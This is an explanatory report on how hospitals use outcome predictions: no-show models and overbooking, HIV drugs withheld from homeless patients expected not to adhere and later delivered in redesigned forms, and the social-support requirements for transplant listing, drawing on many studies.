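The personal variables included ethnicity, religion, body mass index and "financial class", alongside the patient's earlier no-shows. The UCSF team warned that using these variables to overbook could systematically divert care from already marginalised people, according to *AI tools built into EHRs present potential biases to vulnerable patient populations* in Becker's Hospital Review. One of their examples was a patient with obesity who struggles to get around, arrives on time and finds her slot double-booked.

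They rebuilt the model without the personal characteristics but decided this wasn't enough, because the remaining data still reflected patients' disadvantages. A patient's earlier no-shows, for example, might reflect a job she couldn't leave. They therefore restricted how clinics could use the score, allowing only "patient-positive" responses, meaning extra help to attend, and ruling out overbooking. They also recommended that people from several disciplines oversee such tools and that hospitals and software companies evaluate them together.

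No-show rates at the 12 clinics that adopted the revised model were on average 9% lower than in the previous year. There was no comparison group, so the fall may have had other causes. The recommendation is based on what happens to double-booked patients, so it doesn't depend on that figure.

At least one supplier, an American company, has since removed characteristics such as sex and ethnicity from its model after concerns about bias in the United States. *Mixed-methods evaluation of how a predictive model pilot intervention addresses patient non-attendance* describes an English hospital trust that bought this model and used its scores to decide whom to phone. Other hospitals have no common policy on how to use the scores. At the health system with the weaker model, the software scored every appointment but the response "varies by department", so the same score might lead to a phone call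 from one clinic and a slot shared with another patient at a different one.

Patients seem wary of these predictions. *How Patients Distinguish Between Clinical and Administrative Predictive Models in Health Care* (2024) reports a survey of 1,488 American adults in which 37% were comfortable with models that predict missed appointments, compared with 56% for models that diagnose strokes in an emergency. People who had experienced discrimination in health care had about half the odds of being comfortable with administrative predictions, which covered missed appointments and unpaid bills. Respondents might have answered differently if they had known that a high score would lead to an offer of help.

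### Phone calls to patients likely to miss a visit

Several trials have used no-show scores to choose patients for extra contact. The table gives the share of appointments or patients recorded as no-shows.

| Setting | Extra help for high-risk patients | With help | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| American primary care, 2,247 patients | Call from a coordinator a week ahead | 22.8% | 29.2% |
| Cleveland, about 5,800 patients | Call from a scheduler | 33% | 36% |
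| Penn Medicine, 59,994 patients | Automated call as well as texts | 9.6% | 11.3% |
| American cancer clinics, 4,425 appointments | Two calls from a trained "navigator" | 7.2% | 13.1% |
| MRI appointments, 734 in total | Call from scheduling staff | 21.9% | 22.0% |

The Cleveland trial took place at MetroHealth, a hospital system that serves many poor patients. Schedulers called a random selection of patients whose predicted risk was at least 15%, and offered transport or a remote appointment to those who described an obstacle. Among Black patients, 36% of those assigned to receive calls missed their appointments, compared with 42% of those under standard care. Case Western Reserve University's *Case Western Reserve, MetroHealth researchers use AI to improve access to clinics* (2023) announced a 36% reduction, but a fall from 42% to 36% is a reduction of about 14%. The model didn't use race.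 The researchers said minority patients were more likely to answer the phone.

Nearly two thirds of the high-risk patients in Cleveland's standard-care group were not recorded as no-shows. If those patients all attended, a clinic that booked two high-risk patients into one slot would have had both turn up about 41% of the time.

Kavanaugh, Thomas and colleagues (2026) ran the largest trial in the table, reported in *Automated calls added to SMS reminders reduce missed appointments among high-risk patients*. Before the trial, they surveyed 186 patients who had missed appointments, and the most common reason, given by 22%, was not knowing about the appointment. The automated call, which let patients confirm, cancel or reschedule, raised the share of completed appointments from 75.9% to 77.8%, or one more completed visit for every 53 patients in the group that received calls. Completion rose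 most among Black patients.

A lower no-show rate doesn't always mean that more patients see a doctor, because patients who cancel aren't counted as no-shows. Oikonomidi and colleagues concluded from the primary care trial that the calls probably did not increase attendance, even though they cut no-shows by more than six percentage points. Cancellations help a clinic fill its slots, but do little for a patient who cancels because she still has no way to get there.

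The navigators in the cancer clinics had more time for such problems. They called the fifth of patients at highest risk a week before the appointment and again the day before, and asked what might stop them from coming. Each call took two to ten minutes. No-shows fell by almost half. The drop was statistically significant among patients with commercial insurance or Medicare, but not among those who had Medicaid or paid for themselves. It was also significant among white and African American patients, but not among Hispanic and Asian patients, although the navigator spoke Spanish. Some of these groups may have been too small to show an effect, but the trial gives no firm evidence that the most intensive help in the table worked for the poorest patients.

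An extra text message had a smaller but more even effect. In a trial of 158,669 primary care and mental health appointments, it reduced no-shows by about 9%, with no sign that the effect varied by race or by how much the patient had to pay for the visit.

The MRI calls made no difference overall. According to *From prediction to practice*, staff called 274 patients over nine months in 2023 and failed to reach 42% of them. The no-show rate was 18.4% among patients who answered and 26.7% among those who didn't, but people who answer their phones may be more likely to attend anyway. The clinic in the hypothetical case would also have difficulty reaching the woman in the shelter by phone.

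It is also unclear how much the prediction adds. Oikonomidi and colleagues found no trial that compared reminders for high-risk patients with reminders for everybody. They cite an analysis in which texting all patients reduced no-shows by 25% compared with sending no reminder, but patients in the 158,669-appointment trial already got one. A text costs so little that a clinic can send one to everyone, so a score is more useful for deciding who gets a navigator's time.

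### Free rides

Lack of transport is a familiar reason for missing a visit, so free transport ought to help. *Rideshare-Based Medical Transportation for Medicaid Patients and Primary Care Show Rates* (Chaiyachati, Hubbard and colleagues, 2018), an early study in Philadelphia, suggested that it did. The study evaluated a pilot that offered Medicaid patients free rides through a ride-hailing service, and compared the change in attendance at a practice with the offer to the change at one without it. According to *Effect of interventions for non-emergent medical transportation*, a review of such programmes, the share of appointments kept rose from 54% to 68% with the offer and fell from 60% to 51% without it. The estimated benefit is therefore 23 percentage points (14 + 9), but more than a third of that comes from the unexplained fall at the practice without the offer.

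A larger trial by the same group found no benefit from offering rides. It allocated 786 Medicaid patients by the date of their reminder call, offering rides on even-numbered weekdays but not odd ones. About 37% of patients in each group missed their appointments. HCPLive's *Ride sharing does not improve missed appointment rates* reported that, among patients who answered the call, 30.6% of those offered a ride missed their appointments, compared with 34.8% of those not offered one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. No subgroup showed a significant benefit.

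Only 85 of the 288 patients who answered the call in the ride group took a ride. The researchers had offered rides to everyone on Medicaid at the two practices, whether or not transport was their problem, without using a no-show score to choose them. The trial is good evidence against offering rides to all poor patients as a way to improve attendance. It is weaker evidence about patients who have told the clinic that they can't get there. A no-show score alone wouldn't identify them, because it estimates the chance of a missed visit, not the reason.

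### The case for filling empty slots

Supporters of overbooking reasonably argue that an unused slot also harms patients who are waiting for care. *Predicting Patient No-Shows in Community Health Clinics* (2023) points out that overbooking does nothing for the patient who misses needed care, but lets others get care sooner. At a clinic whose patients are mostly poor, those waiting are mostly poor too.

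Overbooking sometimes adds little to the average measured wait. An Italian MRI clinic overbooked the appointment with the highest predicted risk of a no-show whenever it expected enough free time in the day. Hourly revenue rose by 15%, and the average patient waited about six minutes longer, an increase that was not statistically significant. However, the few patients who shared a slot may have waited much longer than average, and the trial's results don't include a comparison by income.

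A trial at a Los Angeles hospital for military veterans is better evidence on who benefits. May, Reid and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive overbooking and active recruitment increases uptake of endoscopy appointments*, used a model to predict which endoscopy appointments in the next two weeks patients would probably miss. In 17 randomly selected weeks, staff offered those slots to other patients, who would ordinarily have waited more than a month. The clinic's use of its capacity rose from 86% to 100%, and 111 patients accepted the offer. After adjustment for other characteristics, African American patients had twice the odds of white patients of accepting, although their share of the bookings was not significantly higher before adjustment.

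Patients with socioeconomic difficulties had only about a sixth of the odds of other patients. The researchers identified them by diagnosis codes for housing and economic problems, the predecessors of the Z59 codes, so they probably missed many such patients. The finding is still evidence against the claim that filling slots helps poor patients, at least when the slots come at short notice. More than half of the 111 patients were booked for a colonoscopy, which requires bowel preparation that is hard to arrange quickly without a private bathroom.

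The Los Angeles clinic avoided one objection to double-booking. It warned the volunteers that they might wait longer or have some procedures rescheduled if too many people came, and they accepted that risk in exchange for an earlier appointment. Overbooked days ran about half an hour longer, so the staff bore part of the burden too.

Phone calls can also free slots for other patients. In the cancer clinics, the navigators' calls increased cancellations by about 16%, and a clinic can give a cancelled slot to someone else without double-booking it. A clinic could call its high-risk patients first, help those who want to come, and overbook only with volunteers. The hardest decision would be what to do about patients it can't reach by phone, since it can't tell whether they still plan to come.

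## HIV drugs: withheld for expected nonadherence, then redesigned

In the late 1990s, some American doctors withheld the best HIV treatment, at least for a time, from patients they expected to miss doses. The disease still killed most people who went untreated, and many of these patients were poor or homeless. The doctors made their predictions without algorithms, but they reasoned much as a hospital does when it ranks patients by expected success. HIV treatment has since become far easier to take, so it is possible to compare how patients in similar circumstances do on the older and newer treatments.

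### The case against prescribing

The new drugs were protease inhibitors, which block an enzyme that HIV needs to make infectious copies of itself. Together with two older drugs, they could reduce the virus to levels that tests didn't detect. Patients typically took between 2 and 15 pills at a time, two or three times a day, some with food and others on an empty stomach, and some of the drugs had to stay in a fridge (Bamberger, Unick and colleagues, 2000, *Helping the urban poor stay with antiretroviral HIV drug therapy*).

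Those who urged caution about prescribing the drugs to homeless people doubted that patients who missed many doses would benefit much. They also feared that irregular doses would produce drug-resistant virus, and they thought the money might do more good elsewhere. Resistance was the most serious concern because patients can pass resistant virus to other people. If the fear was justified, a doctor had a reason to refuse even a patient who was willing to take the risk herself.

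Down To Earth's *Access denied* describes a young woman in New York whose public insurance would have paid for HIV drugs in 1997, but her doctor wouldn't prescribe them because she sometimes missed appointments and doses. "I don't trust her ability to stick to a schedule," the doctor said.

The bioethicist Ruth Macklin objected that year to this kind of judgment. She argued that doctors should presume everyone is eligible, because medical decisions about who gets scarce or expensive treatment had "a very sorry history". POZ reprinted the remark in *It Takes an Advance Team*.

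In 1998, an expert panel took a middle position in the CDC's *Guidelines for the Use of Antiretroviral Agents in HIV-Infected Adults and Adolescents*. The panel recommended offering treatment to everyone with symptoms. For patients without symptoms, it listed the likelihood of adherence as one of five things to consider. It said that no patient should be excluded automatically for a trait that some people associate with noncompliance, but that doctor and patient should judge the likelihood of adherence before starting treatment. A doctor who followed this advice couldn't refuse homeless people as a group but could still judge each of them unlikely to adhere.

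### Who waited longer

By about 2000, only 30% of poor people with HIV in San Francisco were taking combination treatment, compared with 88% of gay men with HIV. Bamberger and colleagues report that clinicians who cared for the urban poor were reluctant to prescribe the treatment because they expected poor adherence. Their reluctance probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since some poor patients had no regular doctor and others may have declined the drugs.

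Wong, Cunningham and colleagues tested the link between doctors' attitudes and delays in treatment with protease inhibitors in *Disparities in HIV treatment and physician attitudes about delaying protease inhibitors* (2004). They used surveys from 1996–1998 of 1,717 American patients who were eligible for the drugs and the 367 clinicians who treated them. Most of the clinicians (89%) said a patient's adherence was important in deciding whether to prescribe the drugs.

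Women, Latino patients and poor patients got the drugs later than others, but only if their clinician considered adherence important. This is consistent with doctors using sex, ethnicity and poverty as rough predictors of adherence, although the researchers didn't observe how the doctors decided. The comparison also depends on a small group, the roughly 40 clinicians who said adherence didn't matter.

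Black patients got the drugs later than white patients regardless of their clinician's attitude. Doctors may have judged them differently without realising it. In an experiment published in 2000, doctors read patient descriptions that were identical except for race, and were more likely to expect poor adherence if the patient was African American, according to the medical news service MDedge.

The survey offers only weak evidence that waiting did harm. Patients whose clinicians considered adherence important had slightly worse physical health at follow-up, but about the same odds of dying. The estimate for deaths is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.6 to 2 times the odds for other patients.

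### Homeless patients who did get the drugs

The first figures on how homeless people took protease inhibitors came from San Francisco. David Bangsberg and colleagues (2000) studied 34 people who were homeless or lived in cheap hotels and had been on the drugs for about a year. The researchers counted remaining pills on unannounced visits and used bottles that recorded each opening. By pill count, the median patient had taken 73% of their pills, and 13 patients (38%) had taken more than 90%.

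UCSF's press release *Many HIV+ urban indigents adhere well to strict anti-AIDS drug therapies* opens by stating that most poor urban patients with HIV could keep to the drug schedule. That is generous, because one of the researchers says later in the release that near-perfect adherence was essential to make the virus undetectable. Still, more than a third of these patients, whom many doctors had expected not to adhere, were taking nearly all of their pills.

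The sample was also unusual. The researchers screened 2,058 people and found 188 with HIV, but only 36 of those were on protease inhibitors. If doctors had prescribed mainly to the homeless patients they trusted most, the other 152 might have taken the drugs less reliably. A model trained on a hospital's past patients has the same problem, because the hospital has treatment outcomes only for the patients its doctors chose to treat. The researchers also paid participants $10 for each weekly visit, and acknowledged that checking adherence may have improved it.

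A larger study, *Adherence to highly active antiretroviral therapy in the homeless population* (2004), followed 148 people from similar places for a year. During that time, 46 stopped treatment. The other 102 took 74% of their pills on average, which the researchers considered comparable to adherence in other groups of patients. At the last visit, the virus was undetectable in 55% of those who continued and 9% of those who stopped, or about 40% of the whole group.

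These results support some of the doctors' pessimism, since more than half of the patients still had detectable virus. But patients who miss the demanding target of an undetectable virus may still gain something from the drugs. Among 76 homeless or marginally housed patients, each 10% increase in adherence was associated with a 28% lower risk of developing AIDS (UCSF, 2001). Patients who took more of their pills may have been healthier in other ways, and Bangsberg cautioned that the benefit over decades might require higher adherence. Even so, a patient who takes 70% of her pills could count as a failure under success ranking and still gain a good deal from treatment.

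### The fear of resistance

Resistance was less common than the sceptics had expected, and it seemed to depend less on patients' adherence than on how doctors had introduced the drugs. In Bangsberg's group, major resistance mutations were found in 3 of the 20 patients who had started at least one other new drug along with the protease inhibitor, and in 6 of the 12 whose doctors had only added the protease inhibitor to their older drugs. If the virus already resists the older drugs, the new one is in effect working alone, and the virus needs fewer mutations to escape it.

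Bangsberg also offered an explanation for the lack of resistance among patients who took very few pills. Resistant virus has an advantage only when the body contains enough of the drug to hold back ordinary virus. Patients who take less than half the prescribed dose probably have too little of it, Bangsberg told Relias Media in *Drug adherence among homeless may be good*. The patients with the poorest adherence had high levels of ordinary virus, and resistance appeared in people who took more of their pills.

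If this explanation is right, doctors who withheld the drugs from the least reliable patients were preventing little drug resistance. It leaves more concern about resistance in patients who take most but not all of their pills, as the typical patient in this study did. The explanation is also based on genetic tests from only 32 patients and applies to the drugs of that period.

### How well clinicians judge adherence

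Doctors also often failed to identify who was missing doses. *Provider assessment of adherence to HIV antiretroviral therapy* (Bangsberg, Hecht and colleagues, 2001) used unannounced pill counts to check 35 clinicians' estimates of what share of their pills 45 homeless or marginally housed patients had taken. The clinicians identified 40% of the patients who had taken less than 80% of their pills, and wrongly suspected 15% of those who had taken more.

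If 40 of 100 patients were nonadherent, clinicians with this accuracy would suspect 16 of those 40, along with 9 of the 60 who take their pills. If they refused treatment to everyone they suspected, more than a third of those refused would have taken the drugs. The other 24 nonadherent patients would still be treated.

Asking patients was more accurate. Structured interviews about doses missed in the past three days identified 72% of nonadherent patients and wrongly flagged only 5% of the others. But patients might be less honest if they knew a doctor would use their answers to decide whether to treat them.

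These percentages are rough because the study had only 45 patients, but studies in other HIV clinics have also found that clinicians overlook many nonadherent patients. Doctors in the 1990s deciding whether to start treatment had a harder task than the clinicians in this study, who were judging people already on the drugs and could ask them how many pills they had left.

These doctors' judgments can be criticized as inaccurate, but a good model's predictions may not be. The Barcelona score for patients starting HIV treatment identified more than twice as large a share of the nonadherent patients as these doctors did, with about as many false alarms. The comparison is loose because the two studies defined nonadherence differently and involved different patients, but a formula probably could have done better than the San Francisco doctors. It would still have predicted how patients would do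 on the treatment clinics offered at the time.

### Making the pills easier to take

San Francisco's health department decided to support patients instead of predicting who would adhere. In the late 1990s it set up Action Point, a storefront centre that kept medicines for homeless people with HIV and handed them out daily or weekly. According to aidsmap's *Helping the homeless stick with HAART*, clients received $10 a week if they came at least once, and could get a pager to remind them to take their doses. They could also practise the schedule with vitamins before deciding whether they were ready for the drugs.

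After five months, 62% of the first 68 clients were still coming. Staff had lost touch with 29%, and the rest were in prison or had moved away. Of the 25 clients who had test results and had been on treatment for at least two months, 64% had a low level of the virus. That is encouraging, but there was no comparison group, and many clients were already doing well on the drugs when they joined.

The centre cost about $4,250 per client a year, roughly the price of one protease inhibitor. It was fair to object that this support made an expensive treatment more expensive, but drugs that a patient can't store or take on time are also a poor use of money.

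Simpler drugs reduced the need for some of this help. By 2012, researchers had compared a single daily pill containing three drugs with more complicated regimens in 118 homeless or marginally housed patients in San Francisco. Health24's *One a day ART pill best for poor HIV* (2012) reports that the virus was suppressed in 69% of patients on the single pill and 43–47% of those on the other regimens. The difference was not statistically significant. Doctors did not assign the pills at random, and NEJM Clinician notes that the single pill's manufacturers paid for part of the study.

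Some patients still couldn't manage one pill a day, which they had to store and hide just as they had the older drugs.

### Monthly injections: the LATITUDE trial

Injections were designed for people who would rather not take pills, and they also remove the problem of storing them. A nurse injects two long-acting drugs, cabotegravir and rilpivirine, into a muscle every month or every two months. The manufacturers first tested the drugs on people whose virus was already suppressed, and American and European regulators approved them only for such people, so a patient had to suppress the virus with pills before she could switch to injections.

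*Cabotegravir plus Rilpivirine for Persons with HIV and Adherence Challenges* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, February 2026) reports the results of the LATITUDE trial, which enrolled 453 people who had struggled to take their pills consistently. Their virus had remained unsuppressed or they had stopped coming to their clinic. For up to 24 weeks, they took pills and received adherence support and payments for meeting goals.

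Only participants who reached suppression during this period could enter the randomised part of the trial. The researchers assigned 152 to monthly injections and 154 to continue with pills. Treatment counted as having failed if the virus returned or the patient stopped the assigned treatment. Within 48 weeks, it had failed for 22.8% of the injection group and 41.2% of the pill group, an 18-point difference (98.4% confidence interval, 4 to 32 points). Two patients in each group developed resistance.

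This is stronger evidence than the earlier comparisons because the two groups should have been similar apart from their treatment. People with unstable housing and active drug use could take part, according to aidsmap's *Long-acting injectables can be a good option for people with adherence challenges*, and in interim results more than 90% of participants assigned to injections received them on time. But the published results combine all participants, so they don't show how much homeless participants benefited.

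The trial also can't show how well injections would have worked for the 147 people who enrolled but were never randomised. Some had probably failed to reach suppression on pills. Others may not have had enough time to reach it, because the researchers stopped randomising people early once the injections looked superior. Patients who still had high levels of virus after months of support and payments are the kind a doctor in 1997 would have worried about.

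In the first part of the trial, at least two thirds of the people who enrolled reached suppression on pills when they had extra help. Suppression didn't last for many of them, given the 41.2% failure rate among those who stayed on pills. A clinic that could afford only a few months of support might see good results and then lose them the following year.

Doctors at Ward 86, a public HIV clinic in San Francisco, had already begun giving injections to people whose virus was not suppressed. They followed 59 such patients, nearly half of them unstably housed. After 48 weeks, 81% were still on the injections and had a suppressed virus. In 2024, an influential panel of HIV specialists changed its guidelines to allow injections for some patients who couldn't take pills consistently, if they had intensive follow-up.

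### Injections at a drop-in clinic

The best evidence on homeless patients comes from another San Francisco clinic, which sees people without an appointment six days a week. *Long-Acting Antiretroviral Therapy for HIV via Drop-in Community-Based Care* (Mehtani, Matzat and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the records of 128 people with HIV who used the clinic in 2023 and 2024. All were homeless or unstably housed, and most had a drug or alcohol use disorder.

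All 24 patients who received injections had suppressed virus at their last test, including 18 who had started with unsuppressed virus. Of the 123 patients on standard treatment, mostly daily pills, 69 (56%) had suppressed virus. Nineteen people appear in both groups because they switched from standard treatment to injections during the study, so some patients counted as unsuppressed on standard treatment are probably also counted as suppressed on injections.

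That overlap makes the groups harder to compare, but it is also informative, because a patient who switches to injections has the same history, and usually the same living conditions, as the month before. Of the 30 people who had started injections at the clinic by October 2025, half had no record of viral suppression in the previous three years or more. In San Francisco, results with pills were much worse for people living outdoors, so a model trained on results from patients taking pills would probably have predicted a poor chance of success for most of these 30 people.

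However, the injections don't explain the whole improvement. The clinic chose patients who were already in regular contact with its staff, and later required at least three meetings in the three months before the first injection, which excluded people who avoided the clinic. Staff did not assign treatment at random, and the researchers warn against attributing the difference to the drugs.

Patients on injections also received far more attention. They averaged 23 clinic visits a year, compared with 9 for those on standard treatment. Each week a small team checked whose injection was due, and outreach workers across the city received an alert about anyone more than two weeks late. Staff gave 19% of the injections outside the clinic, including in shelters, tents and jails, and kept the drugs cold on the way. Patients received a $10 gift card for injections and blood tests. The researchers didn't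 measure what this cost.

A monthly injection on its own could be worse than pills for a patient who has trouble getting to appointments, since people on pills usually need to come only every three months. The drop-in hours and home visits dealt with that problem but took more staff time. A hospital that offered the same drug only at fixed appointment times might get very different results.

### Resistance again

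Three of the 30 patients developed resistance within six months of starting injections. One had lost temporary housing and received two injections 12 and 21 days late. Another had refused injections for a time because of mental health problems and was 83 days overdue. The third had never been late, but staff suspect that they put the first injection under the skin instead of into the muscle because the right spot was hard to reach during a visit outside the clinic.

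The old worry about resistance therefore had some basis. Long-acting drugs stay in the body at falling levels for months after a missed injection, which can give resistant virus an advantage it doesn't have when no drug is present. In these three cases, the clinic added lenacapavir, which patients need only every six months, and the virus was suppressed again. The clinic has since added lenacapavir in advance for some patients at high risk of treatment interruptions.

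A rule against treating unreliable patients might have prevented two of the three cases of resistance, but not the third, which probably resulted from a misplaced needle. It would also have denied treatment to many of the 27 patients who did not develop resistance. With so few patients, the true rate of resistance could be well above or below 10%. A clinic without lenacapavir or an outreach team would have more reason to hesitate.

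### Treatments with no easier form

The doctors who expected many homeless patients to struggle with protease inhibitors were partly right. But they were predicting how patients without a fridge, regular meals or a safe place for a bottle would manage up to 15 pills at a time. A predicted failure under usual delivery depends on both the patient and the service. After years of failed treatment, some of the patients in San Francisco succeeded without first getting a home, because the clinic changed the drug and how it was delivered.

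How far the HIV example applies to other treatments depends on whether they can be redesigned in a similar way. Patients recovering from surgery need a clean place to stay, which an injection can't replace. Some other treatments require years of daily medicine that has no long-acting version. The HIV results don't show how much more support would help poor patients on such treatments, and it might not help much.

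HIV clinics also avoid the hardest choices about scarcity because they can buy more drugs, while transplant programs can't buy more donated organs. Suppressing a patient's virus protects other people too, which is a reason to treat her even at considerable cost.

San Francisco's clinics began using the injections in 2021, more than 20 years after doctors there were deciding which homeless patients to trust with protease inhibitors. Doctors could treat those patients only with the drugs that existed then. A hospital facing the same choice today can't wait for a better drug either, but it can often store the medicine, see patients without appointments and send a nurse, as Action Point and the drop-in clinic did.

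## Organ transplants and the requirement of social support

American transplant centres usually won't put a patient on the waiting list unless a relative or friend has agreed to look after her when she leaves hospital. They also ask where she lives and how she would pay for her care. The case for selecting patients by expected success is stronger here than it was for HIV drugs, because a bigger budget can't buy more donor livers. Appel's *Social Support* reports that more than 105,000 Americans are waiting for an organ. In 2021, 5,758 people died while on the list, and another 5,371 were removed because they had become too sick for surgery. If a transplant fails because the patient couldn't keep up with her medicines, both she and someone else who could have used the organ may therefore die.

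### From referral to the waiting list

A family doctor or specialist first refers the patient to a transplant centre. A team then evaluates her, and it typically includes a surgeon, a social worker, a psychologist or psychiatrist and a financial coordinator (Lewandowski and Skillings, *Who gets a lung transplant?*, 2016). The psychosocial part covers her mental health, drug and alcohol use, past adherence to treatment, the quality of her support, and the stability of her housing and finances. A nurse summarises the findings for a selection committee, which consists mostly of the same team. The committee can list the patient, defer the decision until she has dealt with a problem, or turn her down.

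Doctors' opinions of a patient can influence the process before the committee meets. *Thematic Analysis of the Health Records of a National Sample*, which examined the records of US veterans with advanced kidney disease, found that doctors hinted in some referral letters at whether the patient deserved a transplant. Patients also had a reason to withhold information, because the clinicians who were supposed to argue for them had to tell the transplant centre anything that might count against them.

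The psychosocial assessment determines only whether a patient joins the list. According to Appel, her social circumstances should have no effect on her position once she is on it. Position depends largely on medical urgency, which doctors measure for liver patients with a score called MELD. In effect, centres screen patients by expected success, and the national system then ranks those they accept by risk. If the woman in the hypothetical shelter needed a liver, she could be the sickest patient in the region and still not be listed.

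Centres have good reason to worry about what happens after surgery, because recipients must take drugs for life to stop the immune system from attacking the organ, and they need frequent appointments and blood tests. Lewandowski and Skillings cite an average of 14 cases of nonadherence a year for every 100 recipients, which can lead to rejection and death. According to Tufts Now's *Restricting Who Gets an Organ Transplant*, centres often require a friend or relative to stay with the patient round the clock for four weeks to six months.

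Records from the University of California, San Francisco, link these judgements to listing decisions. *A large language model-based approach to quantifying the effects of social determinants* (Robitschek, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to extract social facts from psychosocial notes on people evaluated for a liver transplant. Unstable housing and the lack of a primary caregiver were each about 24% less common among patients who reached the list. A model that predicted listing from clinical and demographic data had a C statistic of only 0.616, and adding the social facts raised it to 0.717. This model predicted the committee's decisions, not the results of transplants, so a hospital that used it to select patients would be automating its committee's past decisions. Outright refusal on psychosocial grounds was unusual, however, as about 93% of patients received a favourable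 psychosocial recommendation.

### How SIPAT scores a home and a family

Many centres use a structured tool to make these judgements more consistent. One of the best known is the Stanford Integrated Psychosocial Assessment for Transplantation (SIPAT), which Takano, Oshibuchi and colleagues (2023) describe in *Characterization of the stanford integrated psychosocial assessment for transplant*. A clinician scores the patient on 18 items covering readiness for a transplant, social support, mental health, and use of alcohol, tobacco and drugs. The total runs from 0 to 110, with higher scores indicating greater risk.

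| Total score | Category |
|---|---|
| 0–6 | Excellent |
| 7–20 | Good |
| 21–39 | Minimally acceptable |
| 40–69 | Poor |
| 70 or more | High risk |

Three of the items concern support: whether the patient has people to help her, how well they help, and whether her living space is suitable. Takano and colleagues studied 167 Japanese candidates, whose total scores averaged 20 points, about 6 of them from support. One more point for an unsuitable home would move a patient with the average score from "good" to "minimally acceptable".

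The Barcelona score for HIV patients took its weights from the recorded outcomes of one group of patients, whereas the developers of SIPAT set the weight of each item by reviewing earlier research. A SIPAT score of 30 therefore doesn't correspond to any particular probability that a transplant will fail. Clinicians who score the same patient with SIPAT tend to agree, with a correlation of 0.85 in the original research, but the score they agree on may still be a poor predictor of her outcome.

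None of the assessment's 18 items covers income, yet poor patients do worse on it. *A scoping review of the Stanford Integrated Psychosocial Assessment for Transplantation (SIPAT)* (Olivero, Miniotti and colleagues, 2026) describes an American study of 2,825 people evaluated for a liver transplant. Patients insured through Medicaid had about three times the odds of exclusion for psychosocial reasons, mostly because of their scores for readiness and social support. In Japan, candidates without a job also did worse, averaging 22.5 points compared with 18.9 for those with one. Some of the unemployed candidates may have stopped work because they were ill.

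### How many patients centres turn away

No national register counts the patients whom centres refuse for lack of support. The usual figure comes from *Excluding patients from transplant due to social support* (Ladin, Emerson and colleagues, 2018), which surveyed 551 transplant providers at 202 American centres. On average, the providers estimated that inadequate support had excluded 9.6% of the patients they evaluated in the previous year. Among the quarter of centres with the highest estimates, the figure was 21.7%.

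The survey figures are providers' estimates, not counts from records. They also leave out patients who were never referred because they lived alone or in a shelter, so the effect of the requirement could be larger than the survey suggests.

Although 86% of the providers used social support in listing decisions, only 68% thought they should. About two thirds believed that the practice disproportionately affected patients of low socioeconomic status, and 42% were at best somewhat confident in using support to judge a patient's suitability. Social workers and other psychosocial staff were more likely than surgeons and physicians to favour the requirement.

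*A National Survey of Transplant Social Workers on Social Support Assessment* (Chen, Newton and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 141 social workers in the spring of 2024. About 91% said their centre required at least one supporter. More than 80% said that the primary caregiver, or every supporter, had to provide round-the-clock care for a time after surgery, and 93% said the same of transport. A friend with an hourly job could lose weeks of wages by agreeing to provide this care.

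Transplant centres do not always apply the rule strictly. Federal regulations require them to assess a candidate's support but let each centre decide how much is enough. About a fifth of the social workers said their centre had made exceptions, and 60% said it had listed patients even though a social worker had advised that their support was inadequate. The 60% figure doesn't show how often this happened, since a single case would be enough for a "yes". Only 27% of the social workers who received the survey replied, and those who did may not be typical.

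Every respondent also reported trying to find support for patients who lacked it. Nearly all helped patients think of people to ask, 80% taught the supporters what the job involved, and 57% looked into the cost of services and made referrals for help. A patient with estranged relatives and no money would probably need the paid services most.

### What the evidence on support can show

In 2019, Berry, Daniels and Ladin argued in the *American Journal of Bioethics* that lack of social support should not by itself keep anyone from a transplant. They begin by arguing that centres which refuse patients in order to protect organs need good evidence that social support protects organs, and they consider the existing evidence weak.

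*Social Support Does Not Predict Medication Adherence Post-Transplantation*, a 2016 conference abstract by Ladin, Daniels and colleagues, presented an early version of the main analysis. It pooled 18 studies of support and adherence and found an odds ratio of 1.06 (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.15), where 1 would mean no association. Being married was associated with modestly better adherence. The estimates for individual organs were less precise. For livers, the interval ran from 0.92 to 1.86, which is compatible with no association or a substantial one.

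There is even less evidence that social support affects how long a transplanted organ lasts. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which oversees transplantation in the United States, reviewed the question in *General Considerations in Assessment for Transplant Candidacy* (2021). Most of the associations it reports are between support and quality of life after the transplant, not between support and survival of the organ or the patient.

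The strongest reply comes from José Maldonado, the Stanford psychiatrist who led the development of SIPAT. In *Why It is Important to Consider Social Support When Assessing Organ Transplant*, he objects that the pooled studies defined support in incompatible ways, and that most of them leaned towards better outcomes for patients with more support. He also cites research that points more firmly in that direction, including a review of 50 years of studies in which practical help was the kind of support most closely linked to adherence. Adherence was 1.74 times higher among patients from close families, and 1.53 times lower among patients whose families were in conflict.

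One of the less relevant studies Maldonado cites found that liver candidates without a support network were less likely to meet the requirements for listing. Support is usually one of those requirements, so the finding is weak evidence about whether their transplants would have failed.

SIPAT has a mixed record of predicting outcomes after transplant. Olivero and colleagues report that in one large American group, recipients with scores of 21 or more had almost three times the odds of nonadherence. Readiness, mental health and substance use had the strongest associations with nonadherence, and social support was not among them. A study of 182 liver recipients found no association between SIPAT scores and either adherence or rejection. *Psychosocial assessment tools for use before transplantation*, a review, reports that Maldonado's own study found no link between the score and death.

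These null results weaken Maldonado's position less than they seem to, because hospitals have results only for the patients they chose to treat. This problem of selective outcomes also arose with the early HIV drugs. Suppose 100 candidates have no caregiver. For 80 of them this is a serious problem, and half of their transplants would fail. The other 20 cope well alone, perhaps because they live near the hospital and have always been careful with medicines, and 15% of their transplants would fail, the same rate as for candidates with caregivers. If the committee lists only those 20, a study of recipients will find that caregivers make no difference, even though 43 transplants would have failed if the centre had treated all 100.

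Chen and colleagues point out that studies are also distorted because they rarely record the help that social workers often find for a patient between her first assessment and her listing. A recipient whom researchers classify as poorly supported may have had a cousin staying with her for a month.

Both problems can hide a real benefit of support, but neither proves that there is one. Few figures are available on patients treated without a caregiver, and some of them come from stem-cell transplants for cancer. *It Takes a Team to Make It Through* reports that 130 of 150 patients with a caregiver named in their records (87%) survived for 100 days, compared with 16 of 23 patients without one (70%). The difference remained after adjustment for age, type of cancer and how well the donor matched. This suggests that caregivers may matter, but the result is fragile. Two fewer deaths among the 23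 would have halved the gap, and patients without a caregiver may have been poorer or sicker in ways that the adjustment missed.

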